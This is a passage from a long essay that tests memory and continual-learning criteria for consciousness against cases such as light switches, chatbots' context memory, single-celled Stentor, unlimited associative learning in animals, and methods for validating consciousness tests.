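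Whether a change counts as a new state or a new function depends on how we describe the system. A defender might say that the push-button doesn't really learn, because its rule, s ⊕ p, never changes and only its state does. But we can describe any ordinary learning program the same way, as a fixed rule that takes the current weights and an input and produces new weights and an output. To exclude the button, Hoel would have to say which changes are learning, perhaps by requiring that the system apply what it has learned to new cases. He mentions generalisation as part of learning, but his definition doesn't require it. Biologists who study learning in cells and animals have drawn finer distinctions.

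The word "continual" excludes more. A push-button changes only when someone presses it, so it can't meet the condition while untouched. By contrast, version 3.0 of integrated information theory implied that its photodiode was conscious while it held a record but not while the light was writing one.

Hoel's requirement of ongoing change also handles anaesthesia better than the capacity criterion does, because how much a patient is learning can vary while her memory capacity stays the same. But a fast electronic counter changes constantly too, and it is hardly a better candidate for experience than a light switch.

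### Is the memory part of the system?

Within a conversation, chatbots seem to remember what people tell them because the software feeds the model the whole conversation again with each new message. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Hoel writes the input as (x, history), where x is the new message. The same message and history always produce the same probabilities, so he counts the model as static. He points out that people don't need to hear an entire conversation again before adding to it.

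Whether this makes the chatbot static depends on what we include in it. If the chatbot is the model together with the stored conversation, it isn't static. If you ask it twice how many questions you have asked so far, the right answer changes. We can also make the push-button static by treating its latch as external memory. What remains is a gate with two inputs, the press and the stored bit, and it always gives the same output for the same pair. We could likewise treat the strengths of a person's synapses as an input to the rest of the brain. Hoel needs a reason to count synapses as part of the person but the conversation as outside the model.

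He suggests one, which he calls "mortal learning" after Geoffrey Hinton's "mortal computation", which can't be separated from the hardware it runs on. In mortal learning, inputs change the system without any separate memory that it writes to and reads from. This seems to be a real difference between brains and chatbots. A synapse both stores a trace and passes on signals, while a chatbot's conversation is stored in a file that another program could open. But a rocker switch is like a brain in this respect, because the contact that keeps the record also carries the current.

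Many AI systems that appear to learn during use have this kind of separate memory. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the weights of leading models stay fixed after release, and a chatbot remembers a user between conversations by using a database. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that, after each task, turns feedback into rules in ordinary language that the model can look up later. This raised the success rates of two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, without changing their weights. The researchers also had each model use the other's rules. Memory that can be transferred between models in this way fits Hoel's description of external memory rather well.

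Behaviour alone won't always reveal which kind of memory a system is using. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. A model could do this by changing its weights as it plays. It could also reread notes on earlier games, in which case Hoel would still count the model itself as static. To apply his criterion, a researcher would have to check whether the weights had changed.

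Some systems change their weights during use. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its weights when its input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Hoel anticipated such designs and wrote that a small learning module wouldn't necessarily make a language model "conscious of its conversations".

That is sensible, because nobody would expect a chatbot to become conscious when an engineer plugs in a push-button. But the combined system isn't static, so Hoel must be relying on something besides his definition. He says it may matter how much of a system can change and how the changes are distributed, but he doesn't say how to measure either. This again raises the question of how a memory's parts are connected, which integrated information theory tried to answer.

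Developers also have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that safety testers examine a fixed model and expect the public to get the same one. If the model changed with use, the test results might no longer apply. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by letting a released model update its own weights while the file that developers tested stays the same. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly assume.

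If such methods spread, Hoel's disproof will no longer cover the models that use them. He says it doesn't cover models during training either, when inputs change the weights, though he doesn't claim that they are conscious then.

### People who learn very little

If consciousness requires continual learning, someone with severe dementia might seem not to count as conscious. When a reader raised this, Hoel answered that people underestimate what it would mean for learning to vanish entirely. Nothing would have any context from one moment to the next. He thought it very possible that the person would die first, because the brain would lose control of the organs. In his view, all memory is plasticity (change in the brain), and some of it lasts longer than the rest.

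If any brief trace counts as learning, the known cases of amnesia are not counterexamples. H.M. could still learn skills and repeat a string of digits. The sedated patients who later forgot a poster must have retained the researchers' request long enough to understand it. By this standard, a conscious person who learns nothing at all would be very hard to find. The suggestion about the organs is more speculative, and the answer doesn't depend on it.

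But this makes "learning" a much weaker requirement. Continual learning normally means lasting change, but a brain can hold a signal for half a second by passing it round a loop of neurons, with no lasting change to any of them. If that counts as learning, it's harder to explain why a conversation that a computer keeps in memory for an hour doesn't. Hoel can still say that the conversation is external, but then he is objecting to where chatbots keep their memories, since they keep them longer than the brain needs to.

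### Brief traces and self-maintenance

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* proposes that a process is a candidate for consciousness if the way it settles one choice changes the conditions under which it settles later ones. "Choice" is meant very broadly and includes classifying something one sees. The paper says the change needn't be permanent or involve long-term learning, so working memory or a short-lived shift in neural activity would be enough.

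The theory, which the paper calls causal liability theory, has four conditions:

- The process must continue through an unbroken chain of physical causes.
- It must settle the choice itself, though something outside may prompt it.
- The result must affect its later choices.
- The consequences must remain with that same physical process and not just with a copy.

The paper conjectures that meeting all four conditions is necessary and sufficient for a minimal form of consciousness. The light switch objection applies because the conditions are meant to be sufficient. The paper excludes an ordinary thermostat because switching now needn't change how the thermostat switches later, and a database because it doesn't choose between alternatives. It accepts that a bacterium might qualify.

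The push-button is harder to exclude than the thermostat. Its latch persists from one press to the next, its stored bit determines whether a press turns the lamp on or off, and each press changes what the next one will do. The finger only prompts the change, which the theory allows. A defender could say that following a circuit's wiring isn't really choosing, but explaining why a bacterium's chemistry is different would take some work. The paper also requires the result to hold under different descriptions of the system, and the button might fail that test. But the paper rejects adding a complexity threshold just to exclude simple systems, so its theory may have to count the button as minimally conscious.

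The theory also runs into Hoel's dilemma. The paper imagines two identical AI systems called Mirror and Heir. Software repeatedly shuts Mirror down and resumes it from its saved state in a new process, while Heir runs continuously and faces the consequences of its decisions. The two may say the same things, but under the theory only Heir could be conscious.

The paper reports an experiment with four language models in which a new process took over from a saved state after the old process had ended. The new process reproduced the original computation exactly in all 12 trials. So the theory's verdict can change while the behaviour stays the same, which Hoel would count as a refutation. The paper accepts that behaviour can't settle the matter and suggests looking for other evidence, such as whether disrupting these causal relations in animals also disrupts consciousness.

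In *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, Dror, Bergerbest and Salti propose that a person experiences a stimulus while the brain is fitting it into the stream of earlier ones. This process leaves a trace that shapes later responses, an effect they call hysteresis. They consider hysteresis necessary for a point of view but not sufficient, because a system might store its history and adapt to it without having one.

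They add that the system must be an individual, meaning it keeps itself going and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. They therefore think a larger context window or an added memory module wouldn't be enough for a language model. It would need internal conditions that it had to keep within limits to continue operating, and some way of acting to keep them there.

The light switch is not a counterexample to this view. It has hysteresis in the ordinary engineering sense, but it does nothing to keep itself in working order. However, the self-maintenance requirement would exclude the switch even without the memory requirement.

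Dror and colleagues don't claim that their two conditions together are sufficient. They propose to build simulated agents that have to repair themselves in a world with hazards and tools, and to test whether the agents begin to treat damage from outside differently from the effects of their own actions. If the agents did, they would have acquired something like a sense of where their bodies end. But a programmer could write that distinction into a simple robot, so the result would be better evidence that the agents can tell themselves from their surroundings than that they feel anything.

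## Which kinds of learning set animals apart from simpler systems?

If any lasting effect of an input counts as learning, Hoel's condition that a conscious system must keep learning excludes very little. But some kinds of learning are much rarer than others. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed that one kind, an open-ended form of learning by association, can show when consciousness evolved. To judge that proposal, it helps to know what cells, and even solids, can do without this kind of learning.

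### Traces in solids

When you shear a glassy solid back and forth, you push its top sideways relative to its bottom. If you do this by the same modest amount each time, its particles shift for a number of cycles and then settle into an arrangement that this amount of shear no longer disturbs. *Memory formation in cyclically deformed amorphous solids and sphere assemblies* (2018) explains how to recover the original amount from the sample. You shear the sample a little further each time and measure what fraction of the particles move to new places. They start to do so when the new shear exceeds the original amount, so the sample has in effect stored that amount. Shearing the sample beyond it gradually erases the memory.

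*Memory formation in matter* (2018) focuses on materials like this, from which a set procedure can recover the original input. This standard is stricter than having a stored state, and plenty of lifeless matter meets it. Paulsen and Keim (2024), in *Mechanical memories in solids, from disorder to design*, suggest that engineers could use such memories to train materials for useful tasks.

The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman said in Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025) that even a footprint is a memory, and that living things have evolved ways to use such physical records for their own purposes.

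### A cell that stops flinching

*Stentor coeruleus* is a single-celled pond organism that contracts when something jolts it. If the same mild jolt keeps coming, the cell stops contracting. This is habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus.

In *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Makushok and colleagues used an automated device to jolt Stentor cells at regular intervals and filmed them. The fraction that contracted fell steadily. A habituated cell still contracts if the jolt is stronger, so the cells weren't simply exhausted.

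When the researchers followed cells one at a time, the decline no longer looked steady. Of 22 cells, 20 showed a clear drop in how often they contracted, and none showed a second drop. The average declined smoothly because different cells dropped at different times. Rajan and colleagues therefore proposed a model with two states. A responsive cell contracts with probability P₁ and an unresponsive one with a lower probability P₂. Between jolts, a responsive cell becomes unresponsive with probability p₁₂, and the reverse happens with probability p₂₁. After many jolts, the fraction of cells contracting settles at

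(p₂₁P₁ + p₁₂P₂) / (p₁₂ + p₂₁)

They estimated that p₂₁ was close to zero while the jolts continued, so nearly all the cells ended up unresponsive. On this model, a *Stentor* learns one bit, rather like a light switch that each jolt has some chance of turning off. The model may be too simple, since a gradual change also fitted the results for weaker jolts.

UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes how the switch works. Each jolt lets calcium into the cell, where it triggers an enzyme called CaMKII to attach chemical tags to certain proteins. Neurons use the same enzyme to change how sensitive their receptors are. The researchers expected drugs that block protein production to prevent learning, as they do in animals, but the cells learned faster. When a habituated cell divided, its daughter cells inherited the habituation.

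A related species, *Stentor roeselii*, behaves in a more elaborate way. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described squirting an irritating dye at it. The cell bent away, then used its hairlike cilia to push water at the pipette, then contracted. When it extended again about half a minute later and met the dye, it contracted at once, and eventually it detached and swam away. The result had a poor reputation for a century because the one serious attempt to repeat it, in the late 1960s, used the wrong species. Jeremy Gunawardena and colleagues confirmed it in *S. roeselii* in 2019.

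### Slime moulds and kidney cells

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei. It can spread over several square metres, according to Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*. As slime moulds look for food, they leave chemical traces, which they use to detect where they have already been. By Hoel's standard this is external memory, like a chatbot's stored conversation, because the record lies outside the organism. But *Physarum* also keeps records inside itself. It habituates to unpleasant chemicals, and *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that one slime mould can pass on what it has learned by fusing with another.

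Human cells outside the nervous system can also retain a pattern. Nikolay Kukushkin, Thomas Carew and colleagues engineered human kidney cells to glow when a gene that neurons use to form memories became active. Kukushkin describes the results in *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*. A three-minute pulse of chemicals activated the gene for a couple of hours. Four pulses, ten minutes apart, produced a response that was only slightly stronger at first but lasted at least a day. A single pulse as long as all four combined produced a weaker response. Immature nerve cells responded the same way.

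Students learn better from several short study sessions than from one long one, which is called the spacing effect. The effect is common in animals, but it is striking that a kidney cell also shows it. *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* uses this finding in a theory that consciousness builds up from cellular memory. The paper states that the unspaced pulse did not activate the genes, but Kukushkin reports that it did, though less strongly than spaced pulses.

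A very simple system can show the spacing effect, however. Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, simulated a genetic circuit in which a receptor detects a chemical and causes the cell to make an activator, which switches on an output. In a simplified version, the output stays on while the activator is above a threshold. Let the threshold be 1, and let one unit of time be how long the activator takes to decay to about 37% of its starting level.

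- A single dose of 10 takes ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units to fall to the threshold.
- A dose of 5 falls to 2.5 in 0.7 units. A second dose of 5 then raises it to 7.5, which takes another ln 7.5 ≈ 2.0 units to fall to the threshold, for a total of 2.7.

The same amount of chemical therefore keeps the output on about 18% longer if it arrives in two halves. This requires only a store that leaks. If the gap between them is too long, too little of the first half is left to extend the output.

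The same paper describes a genetic circuit for habituation, in which each pulse adds a slowly decaying protein that suppresses the next response. A small change to the wiring produces sensitisation, in which responses grow with repetition. Electronics can also produce this kind of learning. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) cites a paper that presents a minimal analogue circuit for it.

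### Learning that one thing predicts another

Habituation and sensitisation involve only one stimulus. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. At first, a dog salivates at food but not at a bell. If the bell reliably comes before the food, the dog begins to salivate at the bell alone.

In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman and colleagues left open whether single cells can learn by association. Decades earlier, Beatrice Gelber claimed to have trained a paramecium, a single-celled organism, to associate a wire with food, but other scientists dismissed her work. Refractor has since reported a study in which another single-celled organism, *Stentor coeruleus*, learned by association. Gershman told Refractor that he was surprised because nobody had found evidence of this in *Stentor* before.

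Gene networks can also learn by association, at least in theory. *Synthetic associative learning in engineered multicellular consortia* (2017) mentions a circuit that Fernando and colleagues proposed in 2009 for the bacterium *E. coli*. It also considers dividing the circuitry among several engineered cell types, since complex circuits are hard to build inside one cell. *Training Ecosystems* (2026) cites a paper on models of gene networks. According to that paper's title, conditioning increases the networks' "integrative causal emergence", which is roughly how much a network as a whole affects its own future beyond what its parts do separately.

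A latch can form an association too. Let b be 1 when the bell rings, f be 1 when there is food, and m be the latch's stored bit, which starts at 0. Then

m′ = m ∨ (b ∧ f)

response = f ∨ (b ∧ m)

where m′ is the next stored bit, ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The device responds to food from the start. After bell and food have occurred together once, it responds to the bell alone. It needs four logic gates and one bit of memory, so simple association is not a promising sign of consciousness.

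### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka accept that simple association isn't enough. They propose *unlimited associative learning* as the marker of consciousness. It is unlimited in the sense that an animal could never live long enough to form all the associations open to it. As Birch and colleagues explain, it has five features:

- *Compound stimuli.* The animal can learn about a combination of features. For example, it learns that something black and yellow that buzzes and has a particular smell will sting.
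- *Novel stimuli.* The animal can learn about things it has no reflex for and no past associations with, such as a pattern that a laboratory rat has never seen.
- *Second-order conditioning.* The animal can build one association on another. If a dog has learned that a light means food, and then that a tone means the light, it salivates at the tone.
- *Trace conditioning.* The animal can learn across a gap in time. A tone stops, a puff of air hits a rabbit's eye a moment later, and the rabbit learns to blink after the tone.
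- *Flexible values.* The animal can quickly revise how good or bad something is. A rat that presses a lever for a certain food presses less once that food has made it ill.

To support the marker, Birch and colleagues first list eight capacities that they think most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living thing: making information available across the whole cognitive system, binding features into objects, attending selectively, representing the world and one's body, integrating information over time, evaluating things, acting through a body, and distinguishing oneself from everything else. They then argue that an animal needs some basic form of all eight to learn in all five ways. For instance, it couldn't learn what its actions lead to if it confused their effects with events it hadn't caused.

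Unlimited associative learning is proposed as a marker of consciousness, with no claim that any of the eight capacities is necessary for consciousness. An animal that lacks this kind of learning might still be conscious, so its absence is not evidence against consciousness, though its presence is evidence for it. A conscious *Stentor* would therefore not refute the proposal.

### Which animals appear to qualify?

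Nobody seems to have tested the full set of abilities in any one animal. Researchers have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compound stimuli in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate experiments. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about new compound visual patterns and show second-order conditioning with smells. The evidence for trace conditioning with smells is weaker because it is hard to be sure a smell has completely gone before the next stimulus arrives.

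Based on evidence like this, Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates qualify, along with some arthropods (including bees and fruit flies) and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They think sea slugs, segmented worms and roundworms probably don't. This second conjecture is less certain because few researchers have looked for such learning in animals like these, and one species of pond snail has already shown second-order conditioning with simple tastes.

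If the list is right, consciousness probably evolved three times, in the ancestors of the vertebrates, the arthropods and the octopus group. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* places its first appearance in the Cambrian, the period over 500 million years ago when animal forms diversified rapidly. Budson and colleagues, who think consciousness evolved with episodic memory, use brain anatomy to decide which animals have it. A learning test is fairer to octopuses and bees, because their brains are built differently from those of vertebrates.

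### Does learning across a gap require awareness?

Most of the evidence connecting this kind of learning to consciousness in people concerns trace conditioning. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone followed, after a short silence, by a puff of air. Only the people who noticed that the tone came before the puff learned to blink in anticipation, and distracting people with a film interfered with the learning (summarised in Gottlieb 2024, *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*). In 2000 Manns, Clark and Squire asked some people to predict the puff and others to predict their own blink, and only those predicting the puff became conditioned.

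By contrast, people may be able to learn without awareness in *delay conditioning*, in which the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. This difference may arise because, when there is a gap, people have to remember the tone until the puff comes, plausibly using working memory.

But the experiments tested whether people were aware of the relationship between the tone and the puff of air in the eye. A person watching a film can presumably still hear the tone and feel the puff. If so, people who didn't learn experienced both stimuli but missed the connection. The results therefore suggest that trace conditioning requires people to notice a pattern, or to pay attention, but they don't show that it requires experience. Gottlieb adds that attention may not require consciousness either, since people with blindsight can direct attention within their blind area.

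In 2012 Arzi and colleagues reported a form of trace conditioning in sleeping people. If sleepers are unconscious, trace conditioning doesn't require consciousness. But sleepers may have experiences that they later forget, so the finding isn't decisive.

There is also evidence of other kinds of unconscious learning. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, discusses experiments on fear conditioning with images that people don't consciously see. Birch and colleagues expect some simple learning of this sort, but they predict that people will never show the five advanced forms with a stimulus they are unaware of, whether another image masks it or it falls in a blindsight patient's blind area.

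They also make the stronger prediction that experience of a stimulus and its availability for unlimited associative learning "should come and go together". Amnesia makes this hard to accept as it stands. Damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning, yet K.C., who had almost no hippocampus, could perceive and talk about what was in front of him. A defender can give up the claim that experience always brings the learning with it and still use the learning as a marker of consciousness, since a marker only has to be something that never occurs without experience.

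### Gottlieb's objection

Birch has recommended a "theory-light" approach to animal consciousness, in which researchers look for abilities that consciousness helps with, without choosing one theory of consciousness. Gottlieb argues that unlimited associative learning doesn't suit this approach because it would count as evidence of consciousness under only a few theories.

Gottlieb begins with what counts as evidence. Suppose a man regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. He is extremely unlikely to become pregnant, but his taking the pills is no evidence of this, because they aren't the reason. Gottlieb therefore requires that the evidence make probable both the conclusion and an explanatory connection between the evidence and the conclusion.

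He then simplifies the eight capacities. Trace conditioning seems to require an animal to hold a stimulus in working memory, which amounts to making it available across the whole cognitive system ("global access"). In his view, an animal with global access also has several of the other capacities as a result. So he asks whether each theory of consciousness allows an explanatory connection between global access and experience.

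| Theory | What makes a perception conscious | Is there a connection, according to Gottlieb? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | It enters a workspace that many systems share | Yes |
| Prinz's AIR theory | Attention makes it available to working memory | Yes, but it is a close relative of the workspace theory |
| Lau's reality monitoring | A mechanism that assesses perceptions picks it out | Plausibly |
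| Recurrent processing | Later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones | No |
| Higher-order thought | The creature represents itself as having it | No |
| Integrated information (strong version) | It belongs to a system with maximal Φ | No |
| Midbrain theory | It occurs in the midbrain or an equivalent structure | No |

In 2022, Grover and colleagues reported that fruit flies could learn to associate two stimuli separated by a gap of up to 20 seconds. A workspace theorist could take this as good evidence that flies are conscious. But on the higher-order thought theory, a fly would also need a concept of itself to be conscious, and Gottlieb knows of no evidence that insects have one.

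Birch and colleagues had already answered part of this in 2020. They say that theories disagree mainly about which of the eight capacities are necessary for consciousness, and that the marker only needs agreement that all eight together are enough. Even someone who thinks that everything is conscious could agree to that. Birch and colleagues accept that higher-order theorists can't agree, but reply that these theorists have no convincing evidence that consciousness needs the extra ingredient they propose.

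That reply gives a reason to reject higher-order theories, but anyone who makes it also concedes that the consensus has limits. The defenders have a better case on the other theories than Gottlieb allows. A midbrain theorist may well think that an animal with all eight capacities is conscious, even if global access isn't what makes it conscious. Evidence also doesn't need a direct explanatory link. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, though neither causes the other, because low pressure causes both. Gottlieb considers indirect links and doubts that they would work, partly because different structures might produce consciousness in different species. This is a fair worry about bees, but less so about rats, whose brains are much more like ours.

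Gottlieb accepts that the marker may be good enough for deciding which animals to treat with caution, because evidence on even two theories might justify protecting them.

### Could a simple program meet the list?

A hypothetical program receives 100 yes/no features of its surroundings at each moment. It stores a table of links, each recording that one set of features came before another. It also assigns values to a few basic things, such as +1 for food and −1 for a shock.

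The program stores each set of features as a single entry, so it can learn about compounds (combinations of features), including new ones. It keeps the last 20 seconds of entries and links them to whatever comes next, so it can connect events that are separated in time. To evaluate a tone, it follows the links until it reaches something with a basic value. If the tone leads to a light and the light leads to food, the tone gets +1. If the food then turns out to be bad, the program changes the food's value to −1, and the tone's value changes the next time the program evaluates it.

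There are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sets of features. A program that learned one link per second for 70 years would form about 2 × 10⁹ links, so it would not come close to running out of links to learn. Each link takes 200 bits, so 10,000 of them would fit in 250 kilobytes.

Exact matching would work poorly because no two wasps look quite alike, but the program could use the stored entry that differs in the fewest features. Neural networks can handle much of this too. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) presents a network that reproduces trace conditioning and many other effects without being retuned for each experiment. One such effect is "blocking", in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that is later added to the light.

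This version of the light switch objection is harder to answer. The program has all five kinds of learning, at least in outline, yet few people would think a small table of links is conscious. Anyone who claims that unlimited associative learning is sufficient for consciousness in any system has to either accept that the program is conscious or find a sixth requirement.

Birch and colleagues apply their marker of consciousness only to learning that evolved in living things. They compare learning programs to computer viruses, which copy themselves in an open-ended way without being alive. Computer viruses exist only because living programmers wrote them, so they don't refute the claim that open-ended heredity could never have arisen without life. Similarly, a program that learns owes its ability to conscious designers.

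This answers the counterexample, but it means that the marker can't be used to judge whether machines are conscious. The learning may be rare among unconscious animals but common among unconscious programs. By Bayes' rule, it would then be strong evidence of consciousness in a bee and almost no evidence in a program.

The program also raises doubt about whether animals need the eight capacities to learn. If a short table of links can produce all five kinds of learning, evolution might have found a similarly simple method without them. Defenders can reasonably reply that the program's task is much easier than an animal's. A programmer has divided its world into 100 features and specified what counts as food. A bee has to pick out a flower in changing light while its own flight keeps moving the image across its eyes. It may well need attention, binding and a distinction between itself and the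 world to do that. But if so, the evidence that the bee is conscious comes mostly from how it perceives rather than from what it stores.

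## How could anyone show that a memory criterion sorts systems correctly?

To show that a memory criterion works, someone would have to find out how often conscious systems meet it and how often unconscious ones do. An example with made-up numbers shows how much those two rates matter.

### Two invented features

In a fictional example, 100 of 1,000 systems are conscious. Every conscious system has feature A, but so do 99% of the unconscious ones. Feature B occurs in 80% of the conscious systems and 5% of the unconscious ones.

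| Invented feature | Conscious systems with it | Unconscious systems with it | Chance of consciousness if present | Chance of consciousness if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 891 of 900 | 100/991 ≈ 10.1% | 0/9 = 0% |
| B | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 80/125 = 64% | 20/875 ≈ 2.3% |

Finding A in a system hardly changes the odds that it is conscious, while finding B makes it more likely than not. But the absence of A, unlike the absence of B, rules out consciousness, because every conscious system has A. A necessary condition can therefore be useful even if its presence is almost no evidence of consciousness, though this one rules out only nine of the 1,000 systems. Having a stored state is a feature like A.

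The rates also depend on which systems we count, so the same learning can be good evidence in a bee and poor evidence in a program. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* raises the same problem for AI, where it is unclear whether a chatbot should be compared with all complex machines, all computers or only recent chatbots.

### The Pretty-Hard Problem

To replace the invented figures with real ones, we would have to know which physical systems are conscious. Scott Aaronson calls working this out the Pretty-Hard Problem. He knows of no reason why it should be unsolvable, though he thinks we are nowhere near solving it. He distinguishes it from what David Chalmers calls the Hard Problem, which is to explain why any physical process comes with experience at all. Aaronson doubts that science could ever solve the Hard Problem, because whatever the physical facts are, we can imagine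 a world with the same facts in which nobody experiences anything.

The main obstacle, he wrote in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), is that we have no independent "consciousness-meter" to check a theory against. He therefore proposed testing theories against cases that seem clear. A good theory should imply that most people are conscious, and that dogs and horses are conscious to a lesser degree. It should also imply that rocks, livers, colonies of bacteria and the digital computers of 2014 have little or no consciousness, and that a room full of people has no consciousness beyond that of the people in it.

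Memory capacity does badly on this test. By Landauer's figure for human memory, it ranks a memory stick above its owner. It also fails on the room, because 30 people together can store about 30 times as much as one of them, so the degree reading implies that the room is more conscious than anyone in it.

Common sense gives no clear answer in many cases where we most need one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, the philosopher John Searle trusts our everyday belief that dogs have feelings more than philosophical doubts about it. But Peter Carruthers argued in 1989 that dogs are not conscious and that we ought to set aside our sympathy for them. First impressions can mislead us too. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, describes a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked "nonchalant", which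 suggested to him that it felt nothing, but he added that this might be what a crab in agony looks like.

In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert offers a thought experiment about Bob, a deaf man whose glasses turn every sound into text. Bob reads what people say and answers normally, and he remarks on a noisy motorbike or a favourite song. His working memory holds much the same facts about sounds as a hearing person's would, but he hears nothing.

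Schubert concludes that holding the facts isn't enough for sensation. He suggests that a system must combine descriptions in working memory with the stream of sensory patterns they describe. This is in effect a refined memory criterion, since it concerns what working memory holds and in what form. Bob's case supports it only partly. Bob is conscious throughout and sees the text, so his case shows how a conscious person might lack one kind of sensation, but not that a machine with the right combination would have any. The only reason we know Bob hears nothing is that he would admit it if asked, and we couldn't rely on such an answer from a machine.

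### How strict should the criterion be?

Even if researchers established that some kind of memory goes with consciousness in people, they would still have to decide how closely another system's memory must resemble ours. Henry Shevlin calls this the specificity problem in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). He explains that animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly the same architecture as people, which makes theories about people hard to apply to them. For global workspace theory, for example, SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022) asks how simple a workspace can be and whether it needs human abilities such as episodic memory or planning.

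Each version of the memory criterion below classifies at least one system in a way that most people would reject or doubt.

| What the system must have | Light switch | Small table of links | Octopus | K.C., who had no episodic memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any stored state | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Information held for a few seconds | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
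| All five forms of unlimited associative learning | Not conscious | Conscious | Probably conscious | Doubtful |
| Episodic memory like ours | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

K.C. is doubtful in the third row because damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning. The criterion in the fourth row is the worst, because it excludes a man who could hold a conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics make a similar complaint about higher-order thought theories, which seem to exclude any animal that can't think about its own thoughts.

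Studies of people can show that a criterion is too strict, as K.C.'s case does for the fourth one. But every patient still has most of a human brain, so these studies can't show how little memory would be enough for consciousness in a creature without one.

Dennett recommended in 1995 that we first develop a theory of human consciousness and then see which of its features other animals share. De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, defends a version of this approach against the specificity problem. A credence is a degree of belief, so someone can spread their credence over several theories, or over strict and loose versions of the same theory. This is more honest than picking one version and hoping it is right. But the approach leaves open how much credence each version deserves, and for a memory criterion, the answer for the small table of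 links depends almost entirely on those credences.

Shevlin reviewed five approaches to the problem and defended a modified form of the fifth, Birch's theory-light approach. He calls his version the modest theoretical approach. It would appeal to someone who likes memory criteria, because they could use it before theorists agree on which kind of memory matters. They would still need an independent reason to believe that consciousness helps with the kind they chose.

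### Looking at the whole system

Another option is to count memory only when it belongs to a system that also perceives its surroundings, has needs and acts to meet them. This test would exclude a light switch, or even a warehouse full of them, but include an octopus and K.C.

This is a sensible change, but it leaves little for memory to do. Go back to the invented features, and let A be having a stored state and B be having needs and acting on them. Suppose the two occur independently among unconscious systems. The chance that a system with both is conscious is

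0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 64.2%

With B alone, it was 64%. Memory may well belong in a whole-system criterion, but if nearly everything has it, the sorting depends almost entirely on the other requirements.

Quite simple machines can also meet the other requirements. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has to meet three competing needs to "survive" in a simplified virtual world. It estimates which need is most pressing, chooses what to do about it and adjusts its plans as it goes.

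The program also behaves in a way that many scientists take as a sign of feelings in animals. An animal given morphine or cocaine in a certain place tends to return there. These drugs have no nutritional value, so the attraction is hard to explain as an unconscious instinct, and the usual explanation is that the animal liked how it felt. The behaviour also depends on memory, because the animal has to learn which place goes with the drug. Solms and colleagues describe the program as simple and completely deterministic, yet it shows a similar preference.

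They argue from what a feeling is, rather than from the behaviour. In their view, a feeling just is a state that registers a need as good or bad for the system, keeps it distinct from other needs, and takes priority over them when it matters most. If they are right, a machine built to have such states would feel. Someone who rejects that argument will consider the program a false positive, but someone who accepts it might consider the program a correct result. The place preference can't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree that the program has it.

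### Tests that start with people

Medicine takes a more practical approach by finding a measure that works in people who can tell us what they experience and then applying it to those who can't. Researchers call such measures C-tests (tests for consciousness), and one example is the magnetic pulse score for brain-injured patients. In 2024, Tim Bayne and colleagues reviewed C-tests and possible ways to validate them.

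Most kinds of memory fail the first step of this test. Memory capacity doesn't change under an anaesthetic, so it can't distinguish conscious patients from unconscious ones. Later recall misses the patients who squeezed a hand to report pain and then forgot it.

Squeezing a hand on command takes a few seconds of memory, and in a person it is quite good evidence of consciousness. But a voice-controlled lamp also has to store the start of a command until the rest arrives, and nobody takes its response as a sign of experience. The test works in people partly because we already know that people can be conscious.

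A test of consciousness developed on people may not work on other things. When researchers compare people who are awake with people under anaesthetic, they learn how often a feature occurs in a temporarily unconscious human brain, but not how often it occurs in things that have never been conscious, such as lamps. Suppose that only 5% of anaesthetised patients follow a command, but nearly all voice-controlled lamps do. Following a command would then be strong evidence of consciousness in a patient but worthless as evidence of it in a lamp.

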